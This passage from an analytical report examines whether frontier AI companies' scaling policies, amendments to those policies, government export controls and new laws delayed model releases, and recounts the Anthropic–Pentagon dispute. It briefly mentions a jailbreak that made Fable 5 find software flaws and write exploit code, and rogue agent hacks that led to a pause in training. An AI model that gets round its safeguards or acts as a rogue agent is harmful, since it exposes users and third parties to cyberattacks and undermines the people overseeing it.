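| Stopped, for a time | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Offline for 19 days, with limited access to Mythos 5 restored sooner | US export controls |
| Delayed | OpenAI's open-weight models, July 2025 | About three weeks late | OpenAI's safety tests, by its own account |
| Delayed | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Full release 13 days after a limited one | A US government request |
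| Delayed and reshaped | Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Vetted partners only; a public version with safeguards two months later | Anthropic's judgement about cyberattacks |
| Reshaped | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger filters and security | Anthropic's scaling policy |
| Reshaped | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tighter security and restricted cyber abilities | Probably OpenAI's scaling policy |
| Reshaped | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Cyberattack material removed from training | Moonshot's wish to limit misuse |
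| Probably ratified | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety tests squeezed into about a week | A launch date OpenAI had already set |
| Open | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Safety report published weeks after release | Not established |

### Where a policy did change the release

The release of Claude Opus 4 is the best example of a scaling policy working as written. Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company had not established that the model could give novices serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

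The policy then in force gave Anthropic a strong reason to have the safeguards ready. GovAI explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of a company announcement, reports that Anthropic also credits the policy with helping to produce stronger safeguards, including ASL-3. Anthropic is giving a favourable account of its own rules, but the connection is unusually direct because the policy had described these safeguards and the threshold for using them long before Opus 4 existed.

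There is no sign that the safeguards delayed Opus 4. Anthropic had published its plans for them in October 2024, seven months before the launch, so they could have been ready before the model was. The plans included filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring to catch what the filters miss, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Eight days before the launch, the company also narrowed the security standard by excluding more kinds of insider from the threats it covers, which presumably made the standard easier to meet.

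OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in GPT-6 Astra, and noted that it had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company responded to Astra's abilities by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting the copies saved during training and monitoring its use of tools.

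OpenAI released Astra to the public even though the model had the top rating in the company's framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to get it within days. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model it has broadly deployed.

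The policy probably influenced those restrictions, since OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model. But even without a policy, a company would have had reasons to protect a model that can break into well-defended systems. Thieves would want it, customers could sue, and the government had intervened in the release of OpenAI's previous model two months earlier. It isn't clear whether the extra work postponed the launch or ran alongside other preparations.

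### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided not to offer it to the general public. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. The company gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

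Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company says so in a footnote to the system card, and this fits the policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic also judged that the catastrophic risks its thresholds do cover remained low. The footnote is believable partly because Anthropic had an incentive to claim the opposite. It had rewritten the policy two months earlier, and crediting the new version with the decision would have been good publicity.

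Anthropic may also have had other motives. Restricting the model advertised its power, and a company short of computing capacity might prefer a few large partners to millions of users. The evidence about capacity is indirect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company restored public access to the related Fable 5 in July, subscribers could initially use only half their weekly allowance on it and then had to buy credits. That suggests the model was expensive to run, but it does not show that Anthropic lacked the capacity to launch Mythos Preview in April. The cyber tests would have been reason enough to restrict Mythos Preview.

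The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the updated version for vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 automatically takes over certain requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch many harmless requests too, so a programmer looking for flaws in her own company's software could get an answer from the weaker model.

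Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards. The timing also suited the business, since Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. But in the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A company is unlikely to do that for work that isn't delaying a launch, so the safeguards probably did set the date.

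A temporary restriction has become a regular way of selling the models. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is still available only to vetted organisations, while the public gets the same model with safeguards as Fable 5.2. For many users the difference is small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and the gap reflects tasks on which the safeguards intervened. People who work on cybersecurity or biology can lose much more unless they pass the company's checks.

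### Models that nobody can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, and users can strip out many of its safeguards. The company therefore has to take any precautions before the release.

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model, which had been due the following week. He wrote on X that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The company released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks late.

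In the meantime, OpenAI published a test in which its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, imitating what a malicious user might do with the weights. Even then, the model did not reach the High level in the company's framework. OpenAI therefore used its scaling policy as the standard for the test, but Altman did not explain in his announcement whether the policy also required the delay.

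OpenAI may also have had other reasons to postpone the model. It had already done so once, in June, and Altman attributed that delay to an unexpected research advance rather than safety. On the day of the second postponement, the Chinese AI company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, and OpenAI may have wanted time to make sure its own model would compare well. Still, OpenAI gave a specific safety reason and then published work that matched it, which makes this one of the better documented delays.

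Moonshot later took a different precaution, removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept more than four-fifths of its improvement.

Moonshot's change measurably reduced the model's ability. But the remaining score shows how hard it is to remove a skill by filtering the training material, probably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of what was left out. It isn't clear whether a written policy at Moonshot required the change.

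### When the government stepped in

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals immediately. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic also reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

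Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary kept the option of reimposing the controls.

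The government's intervention was the most forceful in any of the cases, and it came from outside the scaling policy. Anthropic's own process had approved the release. If the company's account of the jailbreak is right, the government delayed access to an ability people could already get elsewhere. But the government may have known more than it made public, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

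OpenAI faced a milder version of the same problem later that month. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, at the government's request, according to a company blog post quoted in Fortune (2026). Altman complained that the process was not "optimal". The broad release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

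If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June, the request delayed the release by 13 days. Under an executive order signed that month, companies can voluntarily give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. This could delay a launch by up to a month if a company waits for the government to finish, or not at all if the government runs its tests at the same time as the company's own.

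### Approvals that look like formalities

The clearest sign that a safety review can merely ratify a launch already decided on is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The launch date seems to have determined the length of the review. Rushed tests can still reach the right conclusion, and the report did not show that the model was too dangerous to release.

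Pressure on testing time continued into 2025. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, down from months. Automated testing could explain part of the reduction, but testers who need weeks to learn how to get the most out of a model cannot automate all of that work.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to classify. Google made the model available in March 2025, published its safety report about three weeks later, and described the first release as experimental. The company may have finished the important tests before the release and been slow to write them up. Even so, outsiders could not read the report and object before the model was released.

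Anthropic's current policy allows something similar for models it uses internally. If the company concludes that such a model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. By then the model could have been writing code and running experiments inside the company for weeks. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model to the public, it must publish its analysis at the same time.

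The Claude models that followed Fable 5 passed their reviews with fewer visible changes. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could help novices make known weapons but, with some uncertainty, that it fell below the threshold for helping to make new ones. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, but not close to replacing the company's scientists and engineers.

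The reviews behind these approvals may still have been careful. A company can often reuse safeguards it built for an earlier model, so a careful reviewer might have nothing to add. A better test would be a model that crosses a new threshold shortly before an important launch, when the company has not yet built the safeguards for it.

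## Do AI companies keep their rules when the rules start to bind?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all amended their scaling policies since 2023, and several amendments loosened a rule when a model was close to triggering it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In November it disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Meeting that threshold no longer requires a pause, but three weeks later Anthropic postponed training its next model.

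Other amendments made the policies stricter, and outsiders cannot identify a release that the old rules would clearly have delayed. Laws in California and the EU now require large developers to have safety frameworks, but companies can still rewrite those frameworks.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic said in September 2023 that its new policy would require it to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

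The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 ended that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Making a strong argument that the risk is contained is now one of the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following alone.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay a model don't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which is probably the most likely situation. In that case, the company promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

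Anthropic says it dropped the commitment because one company cannot control the total risk. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. But Anthropic was acting on a problem it expected, since it concedes in the policy that no developer has yet had to stop while careless rivals carried on.

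Earlier that month, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the AI-research threshold. The new policy took effect, and the old commitment lapsed, on the day Claude Mythos Preview became available inside the company. This was then Anthropic's most capable model, and the one for which the old commitment would have mattered most. No public document links the two events, and Anthropic must have started such a large rewrite well before that day.

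### Moving the thresholds for autonomy

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each dropped or downgraded a threshold for autonomy. Their early policies treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running as a serious danger. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for this into a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy among the risks Google covered in 2024, but AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes a February 2025 text focused on misuse and deceptive models. In April 2025, OpenAI moved self-copying to its research category.

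Anthropic said that the abilities it had first specified would not need ASL-3 safeguards. That may be right, but changing the specification also removed a trigger for those safeguards while models were getting better at working alone.

Anthropic's replacement was a threshold for AI research, which it revised repeatedly. In March 2025 it separated the threshold into two levels, a lower one for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic removed the lower level in its 2026 rewrite.

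The change probably had little immediate effect. The lower level mainly required ASL-3 security and an analysis of sabotage risk, and Anthropic had already provided both for Claude Opus 4.6. The higher level mattered more, because the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop if it reached that level without much stronger protections.

On 8 July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the test again, excluding cases in which AI's contribution only makes up for slower progress elsewhere. It said the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and had proved hard to define.

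METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks Anthropic may have crossed even the narrower threshold within a week. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic had shown METR the private version of the report.

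In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than its threshold of a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version included an indicator implying a factor of 1.97 and said that a factor above two was plausible. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the review, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it by then (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

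### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

Anthropic disclosed its decision in the paperwork for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that paperwork. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

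The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy allows the company to count acceleration it expects. But Anthropic has not published its forecasts, so outsiders cannot check them. Zinner found no announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may have disclosed the decision when it did partly because a company can be sued for misleading investors.

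Anthropic did not have to stop anything at this threshold. Its plans for the threshold include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that one planned step was already complete in October, almost three months early. This was a system for finding jailbreaks, which Anthropic wanted to match or outdo its outside bug hunters.

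On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by six weeks or more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work.

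This is the closest known case to a company delaying a model after meeting an AI-research threshold. But the policy did not require the delay, and Amodei called the decision proactive. The delay also affects training, so its effect on the release date is still unknown.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving its successors. Amodei wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a dangerous model is six generations away, in which case the waits would delay it by at most 84 days in total.

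Accidents have also led to pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July, and that another leading lab had already disclosed a similar pause. Companies will evidently pause temporarily when something goes wrong, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

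### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic has broadened the conditions under which it may relax its safeguards because of its rivals. In 2023 it reserved this for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments. A footnote added in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Since it rewrote the policy in 2026, it has not needed an exception, because the industry-wide standards no longer bind it.

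Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google's, since it must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that critics still singled out this clause.

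The reasoning is sound for one company but dangerous if every company uses it. Suppose a model without safeguards already gives dangerous help to 1,000 people, and a company that removed the safeguards from its own model would help 50 more. That company can fairly call its contribution small. But if four companies each do this, they add 200 people. None of them can then do much good by restoring its safeguards alone, because most of the people it turns away can use another model.

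No company has publicly invoked such a clause, so no release is known to have come sooner because of one. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause, but Google's reviewers could probably take a rival's release into account without anyone outside the company finding out.

### The main amendments compared

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Reason given | How close a model was |
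|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Self-copying ability triggers stronger safeguards | It triggers more testing | Such abilities would not need ASL-3 | Not stated in the changelog |
| Google, February 2025 | Autonomy is a risk category | Deceptive models are covered instead, with a clause on rivals | Some safeguards do little unless everyone adopts them | None known to have crossed a threshold |
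| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | No such duty | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Seven weeks before it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked risk, with no clause on rivals | Persuasion dropped, clause on rivals added | Other developers' releases can change the risks | Three months before it first treated a model as High |
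| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse than theft | Eight days before it released Opus 4 |
| Google, September 2025 | No threshold for manipulation | Threshold added | To cover more severe risks | Not established |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Promised delays only in two competitive situations | Stopping alone may not reduce total risk | It was hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI-research threshold |
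| Google, April 2026 | Alerts and safeguards tied to critical levels | Earlier tracking and stronger security | To act before a risk becomes critical | Its AI-research thresholds were still uncrossed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unclear whether AI's contribution counts if overall progress is not accelerating | It does not count | To catch only runaway self-improvement | Possibly crossed within a week |

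OpenAI's 2025 revision also changed how it decides on releases. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Now it can release a model rated High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This may make little practical difference, since good safeguards could lower a model's score under the old framework too. But an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the new version is not much of a commitment because OpenAI is vague about how much assurance it needs.

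Google has tightened its rules more than OpenAI or Anthropic. It announced a wider list of risks (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list. The 2026 version of Google's rules added protection against insiders (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*), a year after Anthropic excluded more insiders from its rules. However, Google hasn't yet faced the hardest test. According to FutureSearch, Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model had not reached either of the company's AI-research thresholds.

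### Do the policies follow the decisions?

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a company whose model technically crosses a threshold, but seems harmless, to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. A company sees its own test results and launch schedule long before anyone else, so it can tell which rules are about to restrict it. The dates fit his prediction. Anthropic, for example, revised its threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5, although it did not say whether the new definition was easier or harder to cross.

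The companies can reply that they wrote the early thresholds badly and could learn this only by applying them. If so, amendments would still come just before important releases, because that is when staff have to decide what a vague phrase means. Timing alone therefore doesn't show whether a company changed a rule to fix it or to avoid being bound by it.

The direction of the changes is more revealing, because honest corrections should sometimes make a threshold easier to cross. Anthropic's two clearest changes to its AI-research threshold, in February and July 2026, both made it harder to cross. Google's additions went in the opposite direction, so the pattern doesn't hold for the whole industry.

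Anthropic also argued in June 2026 that a unilateral pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI had a similar worry but drew a different conclusion, that the pace should not be left to "any one lab", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

This is a serious argument against a long pause, but it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic changed its mind, since the company also had competitors in 2023. By 2026, a pause looked more likely and more damaging. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so their case is stronger on the spirit of the promise than on its wording.

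The argument is weaker against short delays. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the six-week postponement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable but accepts that the field should slow down.

Anthropic also strengthened some of its rules. It now has to publish risk reports every three to six months, disclose when it has removed information from them, and protect staff who report violations. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review. These changes make bad decisions easier to notice, but none of them stops a release.

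The looser policy may even have made Anthropic more honest. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an argument that the high cost of pausing encourages superficial compliance. Anthropic admitted meeting the threshold once the admission had few consequences. If it had meant halting its main business, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep finding that it was just below the threshold of two.

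### What outside checks have found

Nobody regularly checks whether all these companies follow their own policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standard audits. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

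*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders review whether companies follow their own rules. Anthropic has promised such a review about once a year, but it will cover only whether the company followed the main procedures. The review could confirm that the right people signed a risk report on time, even if the report reached the wrong conclusion.

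METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct the public version. The review therefore affected what Anthropic published, but there is no sign that it affected a release.

Anthropic also controls much of what these reviewers can publish. It could have vetoed October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In November it removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other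 developers move faster.

Companies can also break a rule without amending it. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier. More is known about Anthropic's lapses than about its rivals' partly because it publishes more and allows more outside scrutiny, so the lapses do not show that Anthropic complies less than its rivals.

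### When the rules become law

Company policies have become a model for legislation in California, New York and the EU, as GovAI points out. The laws require different things.

| Law | Timetable | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
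| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Undergo independent audits every year |
| EU AI Act, with a voluntary code for showing compliance | Duties since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; under the code, proceed only if the company judges them acceptable |

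New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which that fine is small, so bad publicity may worry them more. Illinois is the first state to require audits of these developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

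Under California's SB 53, a company that violates its own published framework can be breaking the law. But it can legally amend the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

Companies also keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. In May 2026 OpenAI published a compliance framework for California and the EU that applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. A company could therefore break a promise in its scaling policy without violating the framework it must legally follow.

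Whether a company has broken its own rules can depend on how they are worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which appeared to require safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. The company replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that its framework had been ambiguous. No public enforcement followed.

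By early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have been penalized under any of these laws for breaking a safety framework, and none had publicly blamed one of the laws for a late release. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. Audits could make a difference from 2028 because auditors could compare what a company promised with what it did before a launch, although the company can rewrite the rules they would check it against.

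## Does the military go without when a company refuses?

Judging by the two best-known refusals, the military usually does not go without. In 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved its classified work to other companies' models. Nobody has publicly named a weapon that the refusal stopped or delayed. Google's withdrawal from a drone-video project in 2018 had a similar result.

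A supplier's limits on its product work somewhat like an ethics review, since the company decides which uses are acceptable. The company can refuse more easily than most of the Pentagon's reviewers because it isn't part of the organisation that wants the system, but its refusal covers only its own product.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Until early 2026, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

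The most detailed public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on the two sides' emails. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

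In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include similar wording in all its contracts for AI services.

By then a military operation had added to the mistrust. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, reportedly with help from Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the model's use in a sensitive operation, and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that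 the company did not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label for products that could endanger government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

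Amodei refused on 26 February. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said the Pentagon's latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day.

Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. But the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

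### The two sides' reasons

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but thought today's AI models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

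Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance was mainly about the law. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A person would need a long time to piece such records together, but a powerful model could piece together everyone's. Amodei argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up.

The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.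 If that is what they meant, the arrangement would have been a poor one for a commander under attack.

On weapons, the two sides may have disagreed less about the technology than about who should judge it. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that used Claude to choose its own targets would have had to pass realistic tests and, unless it was exempt, the senior review. If Amodei was right that the technology wasn't reliable enough, the weapon should also have been rejected by the Pentagon's reviewers, who would have included Michael as research chief.

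Surveillance is different because Amodei objected to something he thought the law allowed. A lawyer checking whether a use was legal would have had no reason to stop it, so the contract may have been a stronger protection than legal review.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March. The narrower law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit that description. The government did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to reach, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems.

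Lin also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, although he had just called Anthropic a hostile party.

The second law, passed in 2018, is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed, whatever their motives. The Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, whose behaviour Anthropic shapes in training. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that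 Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

The two rulings concern different laws, so both remain in effect (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere in the government.

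On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company complained that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

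Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back into military use. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with a handover.

### What the armed forces went without

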